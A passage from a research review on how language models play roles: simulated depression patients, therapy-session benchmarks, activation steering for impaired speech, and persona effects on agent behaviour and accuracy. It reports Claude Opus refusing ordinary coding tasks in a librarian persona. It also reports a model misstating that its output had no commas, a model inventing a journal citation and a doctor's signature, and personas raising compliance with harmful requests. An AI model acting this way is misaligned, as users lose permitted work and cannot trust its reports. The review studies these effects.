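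The models also faked more crudely than people did. When asked to play a dishonest student instead of an injured one, 15 of the 17 models raised both their total score and their share of "extremely" answers, whereas the human fakers scored no higher than the injured students. Warning the models that questionnaires contain checks for exaggeration removed only 0.37 of a symptom on average, at most, from their PHQ-9 results.

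This comparison comes from one small study, and many of the models' totals were so high that only 14 to 24 injured students could be matched to each model. The exact ratios are therefore uncertain, though the direction of the result is clear.

### A budget for variety

Simulated patients can differ from one another for only two reasons: their personas differ, or the model answers the same persona differently on different occasions. *The Average Patient* calls the resulting limit an information budget:

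H(X) ≤ I(Π; X) + Σ H(Xₖ | Π)

H(X) is the total variety of the completed forms, measured in bits. A choice between two equally likely options is one bit, and each further bit doubles the number of options. I(Π; X) is the information that passes from the persona, Π, into the answers. The last term adds up the randomness left in each answer, Xₖ, once the persona is fixed.

A persona that names one of four severities can add at most 2 bits of variation between patients, because two yes-or-no questions are enough to identify the severity. Any other variation has to come from randomness in the models' answers, which averaged only 0.29 to 0.73 bits per PHQ-9 item, compared with 1.15 to 1.51 bits for real people with the same total scores.

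Over nine items, 0.29 bits each comes to about 2.6 bits, the equivalent of 6 equally common answer sheets. At the top of the models' range the equivalent is 97 sheets, and for the real people it is about 1,300 to 12,500. The four severities multiply the models' figures by four at most, so an unlimited number of these simulated patients would have no more variety than 24 to 390 equally common sheets. The questionnaire allows 4⁹, or 262,144. (Estimating randomness from 50 forms per severity makes all these figures somewhat too low.)

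The inequality holds mathematically for human actors too, and it sets only an upper limit. A persona can contain information that doesn't affect the answers. The researchers tried 400 client descriptions from CACTUS, a set of simulated counselling clients. Identifying one of 400 descriptions takes about 8.6 bits, enough for every client to answer differently. But only 43% to 68% of the completed PHQ-9 forms were distinct, compared with 97% to 98% for real people with the same total scores.

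Adding randomness is a poor substitute for the real variation between patients, because real symptoms tend to occur together. Among people with the same total score, for instance, those who sleep badly are more likely to be tired. When the researchers randomly raised or lowered the models' answers until they varied as much as real ones, the correlation between the simulated and real symptom patterns fell from 0.13–0.61 to 0.01–0.12.

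### Nine symptoms at level two

The budget explains the limit but not why the patients all have so many symptoms. To explain the symptoms, *The Average Patient* proposes the average-patient hypothesis, under which a model gives every symptom the score expected of a typical patient with that diagnosis and severity.

All nine items on the PHQ-9 are core symptoms of depression, so a model that plays a patient with "moderate depression" and treats "moderate" as level 2 ("more than half the days") gives each item a 2. The total is 18, which is in the moderately severe band, above the moderate band of 10 to 14. Real patients have moderate totals because some of their symptoms are weak or absent. For example, a patient with two 3s, two 2s, two 1s and three 0s scores 12.

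The same rule gives 9 for mild depression and 27 for severe depression, the highest scores in their bands. The models' median totals were 12 for mild, 17 for moderate, 21 for moderately severe and 25 for severe. The prediction is close for moderate depression, slightly too high for severe and too low for mild. The most likely answer matched the prediction for 63% to 85% of individual items.

Part of the excess could come from how models interpret the label "mild depression". A doctor who diagnoses mild depression usually expects a PHQ-9 total of at least 10, although the questionnaire's mild band stops at 9. To test this, the researchers removed the label and described only a mild effect on daily life. Both models tested still scored above the mild band on at least 94% of forms.

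The hypothesis also predicts that models will omit a symptom that is unusual for the condition, even when many real people report it. A typical patient has all the typical symptoms and no unusual ones, though few actual patients fit that description. Among people with the same totals on a questionnaire about bodily symptoms, 76% reported fainting spells, while the models reported them on only 21% of forms.

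### Patients who recover in four replies

Questionnaires cannot show how a patient behaves in conversation. *PSI-Bench* (Hoang, Mehri and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated therapy sessions with human ones, using seven language models in each of two simulation frameworks, Patient-Ψ and Roleplay-doh. In Roleplay-doh, experts comment on a simulated patient's replies, the system turns their comments into written principles, and the model uses these to check and revise each later reply.

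The human conversations came from the data for Eeyore, the fine-tuned depression model. In the simulated sessions, a language model played the therapist. Another model sorted each patient message into one of three therapeutic stages or a filler category. In the problem stage, patients repeat the same story with little reflection. In the transition stage they begin to examine it, and in the change stage they reach a new understanding.

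At every turn in the first 16, more than 40% of the human patients were still in the problem stage, while the simulated patients had mostly left it by about turn 3. The simulated patients' mood also changed early. Their messages were mostly negative at first, but positive ones increased quickly by the fourth turn. The human patients were less negative at the start and changed more slowly. At any given turn, 30% to 50% of them said something emotionally neutral, which simulated patients hardly ever did.

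The simulated patients also wrote much longer messages than human patients did. Human messages averaged 18 words, while the simulators' averages ranged from 64 to 319. Human patients varied widely in how often they repeated words, but nearly all the simulated patients used a similarly rich vocabulary. Words associated with depression, such as "always" and "never", appeared in more of the simulated messages but made up a smaller share of the words in each one.

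Because privacy rules make real therapy recordings hard to obtain, the human patients in this comparison were actors and crowd workers, who may have written less than real patients would say. Verbosity also varies between models and may be fairly easy to fix. *Human-Likeness is Multi-Dimensional* (Hosseinpourkhoshkbari, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave ten models the questions that doctors had asked human actors in respiratory cases. The actors averaged 12.9 words per turn, and GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash came within about a word of that. But all ten models used a more varied vocabulary and fewer hesitations and interjections than the actors.

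To check their benchmark, Hoang and colleagues asked 20 mental health professionals which of two simulated patients talked more like a real one. The majority choice matched the benchmark's ranking in 92% of comparisons. This is good evidence that the benchmark can separate better simulators from worse ones, but the two simulators in each comparison were at least four places apart in a ranking of 14, and the professionals agreed only moderately with each other (a kappa of 0.43). The professionals described the less realistic patients as too polished and self-aware, and the more realistic ones as hesitant and fragmented.

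Larger models did not do better here either. The small Llama 3.1 8B scored highest, 61.8 out of 100, using Patient-Ψ, and gpt-oss-120b scored lowest, 33.3, using Roleplay-doh. Hoang and colleagues conclude that the framework matters more than the language model, but their scores support this only for model size. Switching from Roleplay-doh to Patient-Ψ raised a model's score by 8 points on average, while moving from a smaller to a larger model of the same family changed it by 3 to 6 points, usually for the worse. But the best and worst models within one framework were 15 to 22 points apart, mostly because Llama models did well and OpenAI's did badly.

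### Giving the model a real person's symptoms

The obvious response to an underspecified persona is to write a longer one. *The Average Patient* reports how much variety seven models produced with different additions to the prompt. TalkDep in the table is a set of 12 detailed personas written with clinical psychologists.

| Prompt | Variation, as a percentage of real people's (median) | Range over models |
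|---|---|---|
| One line naming the severity | 16 | 9–29 |
| The same, with a reminder that patients differ | 29 | 26–44 |
| The same, with a short biography | 23 | 17–29 |
| A target total in place of the severity | 35 | 27–51 |
| Five real answer sheets of the right severity | 48 | 31–57 |
| TalkDep personas | 41 | 32–50 |
| CACTUS intake forms | 39 | 33–42 |

Longer personas helped, but the kind of detail mattered more than the amount. The biography gave a name, age, occupation and source of stress, none of which determines whether the patient has trouble sleeping. The answer sheets contained no life story but worked best, presumably because they showed how real symptoms combine.

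A richer persona can also replace one kind of uniformity with another. Among real people with PHQ-9 totals of 15 to 24, 42% reported thoughts of being better off dead or of self-harm. The models reported such thoughts on 84% to 100% of their questionnaires with the one-line persona, but on 0% to 20% with the CACTUS forms.

Underspecified prompts therefore cause only part of the resemblance. Instruction tuning may cause the rest, since it seems to concentrate a model's answers on the most likely option, but *The Average Patient* does not test this.

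The most effective remedy was to decide the symptoms in advance and leave only the wording to the model. The researchers gave each simulated patient a real survey respondent's completed PHQ-9 form as private background and told it not to recite the form. An interviewer then asked nine fixed questions, one for each symptom, and a second language model filled in the PHQ-9 from the transcript.

When simulated patients were given only a severity level, two with the same total on the first eight symptoms differed by 0.4 to 1.0 points. When they were given real symptom profiles, they differed by 3.3 to 4.9 points, half to two thirds of the variation in the profiles themselves. Exaggeration caused some of this loss of variation. Five graduate students read a sample of the transcripts and judged symptoms listed as occurring on "several days" to be more frequent than that 75% of the time.

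Real profiles can also test whether an assessment system detects that a symptom is missing. Simulated patients with real profiles lacked 18.8% of the first eight symptoms, so a system that reported every symptom as present would be right about 81% of the time. The researchers' system was right about 96% to 98% of the time. The severity-only patients lacked almost none of the symptoms, so testing on them would not distinguish the two systems.

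Severity scores were misleading too. The assessment system placed 42% to 61% of the patients simulated from real profiles in the correct severity band, but only 20% to 26% of those given only a severity level. The latter had overstated their illness, but a developer could easily blame the assessment system for the errors.

When real profiles can't be used for privacy reasons, a statistical model fitted to survey data can generate artificial ones. These restored about as much variety to the interviews as real profiles did. However, the statistical model treats symptoms as independent at any given level of overall severity, so it misses the tendency of bodily symptoms such as tiredness and poor sleep to occur together.

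### Making patients slower to confide

A real symptom profile determines which symptoms the simulated patient has, but it doesn't stop the patient from revealing everything by the second reply. PatientAct addresses this by limiting which parts of the profile the model sees. The prompt always includes basic facts and the current complaint. The rest of the profile is split into memories, each tagged with the topics that make it relevant and the level of trust the therapist must reach before the model can see it.

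Trust runs from 1 to 4 and starts at 2.5. After each exchange, a language model judges how the therapist's behaviour affected trust and raises or lowers it by 0.25 or 0.5. Suppose a memory of childhood rejection has a threshold of 3.5. If the therapist asks about childhood in the first minute, the system withholds the memory and signals only that the topic is uncomfortable. The patient might then change the subject, give a one-word answer or object to the question. After four exchanges that each raise trust by 0.25, it reaches 3.5 and the patient can talk about the memory.

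Before each reply, the system also selects an emotional reaction and a behaviour. If the behaviour is resistance, it selects one of seven forms. The patient's attachment style affects how trust changes, so an avoidant patient is slow to trust and reacts badly to pushing.

Sabour and colleagues compared PatientAct with three other simulators in 15-turn sessions, all using GPT-4o. Raters with a background in psychology scored the conversations from 1 to 5. For realistic behaviour, PatientAct scored 4.15 and the runner-up, Patient-Ψ, scored 3.52. For the quality of resistance, PatientAct scored 3.82 and the best alternative scored 3.15.

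A detailed profile seems to need a mechanism that holds parts of it back, since a model tends to use whatever is in its prompt. This also happened with the characters who repeated secrets from their scene descriptions. When Sabour and colleagues put PatientAct's entire profile in the prompt, realism fell to 3.27, below Patient-Ψ's score. When they kept the separate memories but removed the trust thresholds, it fell to 3.32. Patient-Ψ beat two simulators that change the patient's state during the session, and Sabour and colleagues conclude that a deep profile matters more than such mechanisms, but these two tests suggest otherwise.

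On all five criteria, the human raters preferred the full version of PatientAct, while GPT-5.4 preferred a version without the reaction and resistance steps. Relying on GPT-5.4 as the judge would therefore have misled the developers. Wang and colleagues had already found in 2024 that language models could not reliably assess their simulated patients.

### Steering a model towards memory loss

The speech of a simulated patient with cognitive impairment, such as dementia, has to break down in a particular way, which is hard to get from a fluent model by instructing it. *Beyond Prompt* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) instead alters the model's internal activity while it writes.

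The researchers first collect pairs of examples that differ in one deficit. One pair contrasts an instruction to play someone with severe memory problems with an instruction to play someone with a good memory. Another contrasts a confused answer with a clear answer to the same question. The researchers record the model's internal activity as it processes each half of a pair, then average the differences across pairs to get a steering vector, a list of numbers that represents the deficit. Adding this vector to the model's activity pushes the output towards forgetfulness.

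The usual way to make the effect stronger is to multiply the vector by a larger number, but this is unstable and can produce gibberish. Zhang and colleagues keep the strength fixed and vary how often they apply it:

h′ = h + z·v

Here h is the internal activity at one layer, v is the steering vector at its fixed strength, and z is 1 with probability s and 0 otherwise. With s = 0.2, the system applies the vector to about one word or word fragment in five, causing occasional lapses. With s = 0.8, it applies the vector to about four in five, and the impairment is pervasive.

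The method covered memory, attention, processing speed, reasoning and social behaviour. When a language model played the therapist, human evaluators recognised the intended deficit in 84% of dialogues from the small model Qwen3-8B with steering. Prompting the much larger GPT-5 achieved 68% at best. Steering was also much better at conveying severity. When evaluators ranked mild, moderate and severe dialogues, their rankings agreed with the intended order at 0.92 out of 1.

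The results warrant some caution because a language model wrote the examples that define each deficit, and the evaluators were volunteers from the researchers' group and their colleagues. The method also needs access to a model's internals and handles only one deficit at a time, whereas many real patients have several. It probably doesn't stop simulated patients from resembling one another either. The steering vector is an average over many examples, so it should produce the typical forgetful patient at a chosen severity. Differences between patients are then mostly random, and the questionnaire results suggest that random variation does not reproduce the way real symptoms combine.

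### The same flattening in simulated surveys

Depression is convenient for studying this loss of variety because researchers can hold the severity score constant, but the loss also occurs when models play other roles. *The Average Patient* cites several earlier studies in which models playing survey respondents gave less varied answers than the people they represented. A demographic label such as "retired farmer" leaves as many details about a person unspecified as "moderate depression" does.

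The results for patients suggest that, in a survey, giving each simulated farmer a name, a home town and a family may add little if those details have no bearing on the question. Giving each one a real farmer's answers to related questions should help more, just as a real patient's symptoms did.

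## How does a role in the prompt change what an agent does?

The tests so far have mostly covered what a model writes in character. An agent also searches, buys, runs code and decides when to stop, and a role may affect these actions differently from what the agent writes. Suppose an operator gives a purchasing agent the persona of a cautious accountant. The operator hopes the agent will check more invoices, not just sound careful, without getting worse at reading a spreadsheet. An evaluation should therefore measure both whether the role governs the agent's actions and whether it changes the agent's performance in ways nobody asked for.

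### One investigation told as three stories

Wang, Lester and Srivastava (2026), in *The Story Shapes the Agent*, built three text games with different stories that pose the same kind of decision. In one, a student on a tropical island investigates a disease outbreak. In another, a support engineer looks for a fault in a company's computers, and in the third, a detective tries to solve a diamond theft in a Victorian mansion.

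Each game has four stages and six locations. At every turn the agent chooses whether to read a document, talk to a character, run a test or move to another location. It can use each source only once per stage, so it has to be selective.

The ten personas describe learning styles. One learner prefers conversation, another reads slowly and persists, and a third trusts first impressions. Each description is about 80 words long and stays the same in all three games. Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o and GPT-OSS-120B each played seven scenarios of each game three times with each persona, for a total of 1,890 sessions.

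Wang and colleagues then calculated how much of the variation in each kind of action came from the story and how much from the persona. For reading, talking and testing, the story explained 5 to 31 times as much as the persona. The persona explained more than the story only for how often Llama moved (25% of the variation, compared with 21%). The table gives GPT-4o's average share of each action, and the other two models showed the same pattern.

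| Action | Island disease | Computer fault | Mansion theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 24% | 58% | 39% |
| Talking | 29% | 6% | 18% |
| Testing | 6% | 7% | 19% |

Wang and colleagues call these tendencies narrative priors and attribute them to associations in the training text, where medical staff consult people, computer staff read documentation and detectives examine evidence. To test this, they added a fourth game, about a kitchen inspector, and predicted that GPT-4o would talk more in it than it had on average in the first three. Talking made up 21% of its actions in the new game, compared with an average of 18% in the earlier ones. GPT-4o also kept its preferences when they replaced the names of the actions with codes such as ACTION_ALPHA, although this test had only seven sessions per game.

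Wang and colleagues' figures are more mixed than their claim that the habits hurt more often than they help. Reading correlated positively with success in the computer game for all three models. For talking on the island and testing in the mansion, three of the six correlations with success were clearly negative, one was clearly positive and two were too weak to interpret.

### What the comparison leaves open

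The ratio of 5 to 31 depends on which stories and personas the researchers chose. Three very different settings will produce more variation than ten mild learning styles. Within a single game, the personas still had large effects. On the island, Llama's success rate ranged from 0% with some personas to 100% with others.

As part of the story, the instructions told the agent that it was a student, a support engineer or a detective, so some of the effect attributed to the story in the study may come from the occupational role. For example, testing alibis is part of a detective's job. To separate the two effects, researchers would need to put the detective in the computer game and the engineer in the mansion.

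An agent can play a role faithfully and still behave differently in different settings, since a sociable engineer still has to read error logs. An agent faithfully playing a sociable role should talk more than other agents in the same game, whatever the average is there. Wang and colleagues also measured this, by expressing each persona's behaviour relative to the average for its game and then correlating the results between games. A persona that shifts behaviour in the same way everywhere scores 1, and one with no consistent effect scores about 0.

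The conversational persona averaged 0.44 across the three models and reached 0.80 with Llama. Most personas did worse, and some personas' scores varied widely between models. For example, the confident, decisive persona scored 0.73 with Llama but −0.15 with GPT-OSS.

An agent can therefore talk in role without acting in role. An agent with a careful persona might write measured, thorough messages and still consult the same sources in the same order as one with a hasty persona. Wang and colleagues recorded only actions, so they didn't measure how often this happens, but a test that scores only the wording would miss it. A better test compares the agent's choices with and without the persona, as ANIMASK does.

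### Personas that name an action

The personas that carried over best between games tended to mention something the agent could do. For example, "prefers learning through conversation" corresponds to an action the agent can choose, while "focuses on overall concepts" does not.

To test this, Wang and colleagues rewrote the conversational persona without its concrete words, so that it valued "collaborative epistemic exchange and dialogic sense-making". With GPT-4o, the consistency score fell from an already low 0.22 to 0.01, with a plausible range for the fall of 0.04 to 0.38. The rewrite was also full of jargon, so the model may have responded to its obscurity as well as its abstractness. A second persona's score fell by 57% in the same kind of test. Its starting score there was 0.86, which is hard to reconcile with its score of about 0 with GPT-4o in the main results.

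Direct orders had more effect but did not remove the influence of the story. When Wang and colleagues told agents to devote at least 60% of their actions to one type of action, that type increased in eight of nine cases, but its share still differed by 17 to 27 percentage points between games.

The result is similar in programming. In *The Librarian Who Refused to Code*, Salomon, Israel and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 twelve programming tasks with four different prompts. One prompt had no persona, and the other three each had several paragraphs about a different character: a thorough engineer called Maya, a minimalist engineer called Ron or a research librarian called Linnea. Ron's biography mentions that his code tends to run short. With Ron's prompt, Opus wrote 30% less text and GPT-5.5 25% less, so both models acted on a stated habit.

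The librarian's biography contains nothing about programming, and Opus and GPT-5.5 responded to it differently. Opus began most of its answers by saying it was a librarian, not a software developer, and in 12 of 60 it wrote no code. In one it replied, "I think you've got the wrong Linnea, or at least the wrong desk." Its average share of tests passed fell from 0.92 to 0.67. The 12 refusals account for roughly three quarters of that fall, since an answer with no code passes no tests. GPT-5.5 never refused or mentioned being a librarian, and its average went from 0.97 to 0.95.

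Opus played the role more faithfully of the two, because most librarians would say much the same, but it was the worse programming assistant. Salomon and colleagues had planned the librarian only as a comparison and counted the refusals after reading the answers, so the finding needs to be replicated. But the difference between 12 refusals and none is large, and it means an operator can't assume that a persona that is harmless on one model will be harmless on another.

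### Roles that fade during a long conversation

In the three games, the software cleared the agent's context after each stage and reminded it of its persona, so fading over a long conversation cannot explain why the personas were weak. Many real agents and chatbots instead work in one long conversation, with the persona given only at the start.

*Persistent Personas?* (Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models from the Gemma, Qwen, Nemotron and Gemini families in conversations of more than 100 rounds. The models played eight fictional characters, including the boastful Gaston and the spaceship computer HAL 9000. In half the conversations, the user interviewed the character about its life and tastes. In the others, the user asked for ordinary help, such as a recipe or a travel plan.

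The researchers generated each conversation once and cut it at ten points, from the beginning to the end, because writing a new conversation of that length for every test question would have cost too much. They put each shortened conversation before the same test questions and compared the answers. Any change therefore came from the length and content of the conversation, not from harder questions.

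As conversations went on, the models' style, consistency and knowledge of the character all declined, and faster when the user was asking for help. Their answers to personality questions moved from the character's known traits towards those of the same model with no persona. By the end, a program that looks for distinctive word patterns found 41% fewer differences between answers with and without a persona. Even the longest conversations filled less than three quarters of the text the model could process, so the persona was still in its input.

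Models thus return to their default behaviour instead of becoming erratic. A tutor told to ask Socratic questions, for example, would gradually start giving answers. Someone who checks only whether the answers are correct may see no problem. Models with personas also complied with more harmful requests at first than models without them, but the difference shrank as the persona faded.

The persona faded less in larger models, but it faded even in the largest. All seven models date from 2025 or earlier, and 100 rounds is longer than nearly all ordinary chats. The finding is most relevant to companions and tutors that people use for weeks, and to agents that work through long lists of tasks. Luz de Araujo and colleagues suggest keeping only the persona and the parts of the conversation that are relevant to the current request. Repeating the persona at intervals is a simpler remedy.

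### Identities with no bearing on the task

Operators sometimes give an agent a nationality, a gender or a religion to make it seem more like a person. None of these should affect how well it queries a database. *From Biased Chatbots to Biased Agents* (Cao, Sun and Yue, 2025) tested 23 such personas, including some occupations, on GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen3-235B.

The study used five benchmarks. In ALFWorld, the agent does chores in a simulated home, and in WebShop, it finds and buys products. The other three involve a competitive card game, operating system commands, and database queries. The table shows each model's score without a persona, followed by the range of its scores with six personas about race or origin.

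| Benchmark | GPT-4o-mini | DeepSeek V3 | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game | 78.2 (59.1–70.9) | 71.2 (45.0–77.0) | 61.7 (37.9–57.9) |
| ALFWorld | 52.0 (46.0–56.0) | 86.0 (86.0–92.0) | 72.0 (70.0–76.0) |
| Operating system | 34.0 (31.9–38.2) | 31.9 (31.9–38.2) | 45.8 (43.1–49.3) |
| Database | 50.7 (48.0–51.3) | 33.7 (32.7–33.7) | 55.7 (54.3–56.7) |
| WebShop | 58.2 (57.2–58.9) | 57.0 (56.7–58.5) | 60.6 (61.5–63.6, with one at 60.2) |

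The drops that Cao and colleagues highlight all come from the card game. GPT-4o-mini's score fell by 19.1 percentage points when it played someone "from America", and DeepSeek's fell by 26.2 when it played someone "from Africa". Cao and colleagues report these as percentages, but they are percentage points, and the relative drops are 24% and 37%. On the other benchmarks, the changes were small and often improvements. DeepSeek did at least as well on household chores with each of the six personas as with none.

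Noise could account for much of this. The ALFWorld scores move in steps of two points, which suggests 50 household tasks. If so, GPT-4o-mini failed three more tasks with a male persona than without one, which lowered its score to 88% of normal. Cao and colleagues connect that drop to stereotypes about men and housework, but three tasks are weak evidence for this. They report no repeated runs or significance tests. With 23 personas, three models and five benchmarks, there are up to 345 comparisons, and the largest of that many noisy differences will look large even if personas have no effect.

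The card game result is harder to dismiss, because 17 of the 18 scores in that row are below the score without a persona. But each model was run only once without a persona, and if that run scored high by chance, every persona will seem to do harm. That run also lacked the short exchange that introduced each persona, in which the assistant promises to answer the user's questions. The promise itself might interfere with an agent's card playing. Testing a neutral role introduced in the same way would have shown how much the exchange affects the score.

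Neither problem explains the differences between personas. DeepSeek scored 77.0 in the card game as a white person and 45.0 as someone from Africa, with the same introduction and baseline. Qwen did worst as a white person, so the models share no single stereotype. Either the identities affect each model differently or card game scores vary a great deal from run to run. Distinguishing these explanations would require repeated runs.

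In *Scientific Agents*, Kassis (2026) ran the same 60 bioinformatics problems three times, with and without a long professional profile. The profile's effect was −11.7 percentage points in the first run, −18.3 in the second and 0.0 in the third, so a single run could have shown either a serious loss or no effect.

### Names, favourite colours and other irrelevant details

In better-controlled tests on question answering, irrelevant details do change models' scores. *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?* (Luz de Araujo and Roth, 2024) compared 162 personas with 30 paraphrases of "helpful assistant", which show how much wording alone changes a model's score. Scores varied more across the personas than across the paraphrases in all seven models and on every dataset.

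Some of that variation may be good role-play. On a test of popular misconceptions, GPT-3.5 was 38.6 points more accurate as an asexual person, its best persona, than as a person with a fascist ideology, its worst. A believer in fascism might well hold more false beliefs. GPT-4's accuracy varied much less, with a gap of 4.6 points between its best and worst personas when averaged over three datasets.

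A role can lower a model's accuracy even when it adds only an irrelevant detail, such as a name or a favourite colour. In *Principled Personas*, Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) tested nine open models on 27 tasks covering mathematics, science, law and other subjects. Before the questions, they told the models things like "Your favorite color is green", using twelve names and six colours. Accuracy fell by almost 30 percentage points in the worst case.

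That figure describes the worst combination. For each model and task, the researchers took the lowest accuracy among the twelve names, or among the six colours, and subtracted the accuracy with no persona. Even if names had no effect, the lowest of twelve slightly noisy scores would usually fall below the baseline, so this measure is biased towards finding harm. But a separate regression using every persona also found a significant average loss from names and colours, so the effect is real, though usually much smaller than 30 points.

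Larger models were not reliably less sensitive to irrelevant persona attributes. The researchers also tried telling the model to ignore these attributes, and having it answer without the persona and then revise the answer in role. Both methods helped the two models with 70 billion parameters or more but made the smaller ones worse. Revising also weakened the effect of attributes that should matter, such as a persona's level of education.

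### The same task with and without a role

Most users who assign a role want something like a doctor's priorities or an editor's eye. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, measured what such users gain and lose. They began with logs of real conversations in which someone had given a chatbot a role and then a task. They made two prompts from each conversation, identical except that only one included the role. For example, one prompt asked for code that predicts sepsis, and the other made the same request but added "as a data scientist". They removed tasks that would have made no sense without the role.

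Both prompts in a pair also included the same one to three extra instructions, such as to write exactly eight sentences, avoid a certain word or use no commas. A program checked whether each answer followed them. To assess the content, a language model answered a list of yes-or-no questions written without knowledge of the role, and the researchers converted the results to scores from 1 to 5. One of these scores, expert depth, covers skills such as setting priorities and noticing exceptions. Each model answered about 1,340 pairs of prompts.

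| Model | All extra instructions obeyed, no role | With role | Expert depth, no role | With role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 76.9% | 52.4% | 2.56 | 3.55 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 80.3% | 53.4% | 2.84 | 3.76 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 80.3% | 53.2% | 2.93 | 3.91 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 84.5% | 55.6% | 3.24 | 4.20 |
| GPT-5.4 | 78.4% | 58.3% | 3.45 | 3.83 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.9% | 58.0% | 3.26 | 3.25 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89.4% | 60.1% | 3.28 | 3.80 |
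| Llama 3.3 70B | 89.0% | 58.9% | 1.99 | 2.04 |

With a role in the prompt, every model's obedience to the extra instructions fell by 17 to 30 percentage points. In one example, a user asked for a regular expression (a search pattern) that finds mentions of a thirteenth month's salary in German text, and the extra instruction banned commas. Without a role, the model returned only the pattern. When told to act as an analyst, it added an introduction, an explanation and a usage note. These contained four commas, although the model said that the pattern had none, as requested.

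This example fits the wider result, in which the largest losses were on instructions that apply to the whole text, such as word limits and banned words. Losses were smaller on rules about titles and section labels. A role seems to encourage the model to explain more, which gives it more chances to break a rule. But length alone is not the cause, because adjusting for it barely changed the result.

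With a role in the prompt, expert depth rose in six models, stayed flat in Claude Sonnet 4.6 and did not change significantly in Llama. Sonnet also got slightly worse at producing complete, usable work. The gains in the six models are partly due to length, since answers in role were longer. Among pairs of answers of similar length from the Qwen models, depth rose by 0.46 points, about half of the 0.97 measured before matching for length.

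The measured gain also depends on the judge. The main judge, Qwen3.5-397B, was also one of the models under test. When four judges scored the same 200 pairs from that model, all of them gave higher depth scores with a role. The gain was 0.35 points with Qwen as judge and 0.37 with Gemini, but 0.05 with Claude Opus 4.8. Three human raters agreed well with the main judge about depth, so the improvement is probably real, though Claude's score leaves its size in doubt.

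The extra detail was sometimes invented. One model refused to write a medical case study with references to images when it had no role. When given the role of a medical researcher, it wrote the study and made up a journal article and an approving signature from a doctor who doesn't exist. Ji and colleagues examined 321 answers with unsupported specifics, most often statistics, that the largest Qwen model gave in a role. Answers of similar length contained about as many unsupported specifics with a role as without one, so the role seems to add inventions mainly by making answers longer.

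### Why the later turns are harder to compare

Each conversation lasted up to five rounds, with a language model playing the user. In the first round, the two prompts differ only in the role, so any systematic difference between the answers must come from the role. In later rounds, the simulated user replies to the previous answer.

In the sepsis example, the answer in role discussed the risk of giving too much fluid to patients with brain injuries. A user who reads that may ask about fluids next, while one who reads a generic answer may ask how to install the software. If the answer about fluids then goes deeper than the one about installation, that is partly because the user asked a deeper question. The role still caused the difference indirectly, but comparing these later answers doesn't show how the role changes the answer to a given request. Ji and colleagues acknowledge this and treat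 the later rounds as a description of where each conversation went.

The problem doesn't seem to affect the fall in obedience. Ji and colleagues report about 33,000 checks, which matches one scored answer per conversation, and that would be the first answer. Scores for depth are more likely to be affected, because the judge also read later answers. A cleaner design would keep the earlier part of the conversation the same and change only the role, much as the test of fading personas reused the same conversations.

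Luz de Araujo and colleagues found a similar drop in performance when they gave models playing fictional characters instructions with checkable constraints. In most rounds, the models followed fewer of the constraints than they did without a persona.

### Expert labels and accuracy

Telling a model that it is an expert, a popular piece of prompting advice, does little on questions with one right answer. In the study that tested names and colours, Luz de Araujo and colleagues found that expert personas helped or made no significant difference in 78% to 100% of tasks, depending on the model and the kind of expert. They often made no difference and sometimes did harm. With a very narrow specialist persona, Gemma 2 27B got worse on 22% of tasks and better on only half as many.

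Specific labels worked better than broad ones. The label "an expert in math" produced no significant average gain, but labels fitted to the individual question, such as an expert in elastic collisions for a problem about two carts, produced a small one. Each narrowing of the speciality added about 0.8 percentage points. Luz de Araujo and Roth found a similar pattern in older models. The psychologist persona beat the model without a persona on psychology questions, but none of the personas was best across all subjects.

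Longer descriptions don't seem to help either. Kassis tested profiles from a public library of 503 that Kassis's own company had published. A typical profile describes a profession's methods, tools and common mistakes in about 2,500 words. Gemini 3.8 Flash answered 4,488 science questions under five conditions: with the right profile, a profile from an unrelated field, general advice on rigour, one sentence naming the role, and none of these.

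The right profile lowered accuracy by 0.6 percentage points on average, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and did no better than the wrong profile. It also made each answer cost 2.2 to 4.5 times as much.

The profile lowered the success rate more on the bioinformatics problems, where the agent used software tools. Over the three runs, the agent solved 46.7% of the problems with the profile and 56.7% without it. Each attempt had a limit on time and on the amount of text processed, and the software resent the whole profile at every step. Agents reached a limit in 88 of 180 attempts with the profile and 61 of 180 without it. In the first run, about 88% of the attempts that finished within the limits succeeded, with or without the profile. The profile apparently lowered the success rate more by making agents reach the limits than by harming their reasoning, though the attempts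 that finished may also have been the easier ones.

These results are compatible with the gains in expert depth. A multiple-choice question tests the model's knowledge, and calling the model a cardiologist adds nothing to that knowledge. An open-ended request doesn't fully specify what to include or how much detail to give, and a role can change both.

### When a role label helps

A role is useful when it settles something that the request leaves open. For example, adding "as the tenant's lawyer" to "Review this contract" specifies whose interests matter. Roles also help with advice, feedback and explanations for a particular audience, provided that somebody checks the statistics and references. If the answer must also follow strict formatting rules, the operator could have the model draft it in role and then apply the rules with a second prompt that leaves out the role.

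There is little reason to add a role for questions with a definite answer. A label that names the exact speciality might raise scores by about a point on some models, while a long profile uses more of the agent's budget and can leave it with too little to finish. Names, nationalities and hobbies are best left out unless they serve a purpose, such as simulating real people. Researchers who need these details should run the agent several times and include a neutral role introduced in the same words.

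A prompt meant to change what an agent does should name the actions. An agent playing a cautious accountant is more likely to check invoices if the persona includes the detail that she compares every invoice with its order before paying. Even then, the operator should count how many invoices the agent opens, and keep counting late in a long session.

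## Does fine-tuning on characters improve the portrayal of new or obscure ones?

Most researchers who fine-tune models for role-play use famous characters, because books, scripts and encyclopedias supply plenty of text about them. If a model scores higher after training on conversations with Socrates, it may have improved only at playing Socrates, at playing ancient philosophers in general, or even at playing unrelated roles, such as a ski-lift inspector in Georgia. Someone who needs the inspector probably has no transcripts of one, so training on Socrates helps them only if the improvement carries over to roles with no training data of their own.

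### One model for each character

Shao, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Character-LLM*, trained a separate copy of LLaMA 7B, a small base model, to play each of nine figures, including Beethoven, Cleopatra, Socrates and the wizard Voldemort. For each figure, they split a profile, usually the Wikipedia page, into pieces, and GPT-3.5 used these to list scenes that had probably taken place in each period of the figure's life. It then expanded every scene into a script, with dialogue for everyone present and private thoughts for the main figure only. For example, a sentence about Beethoven's harsh musical education could become a lesson with his father.

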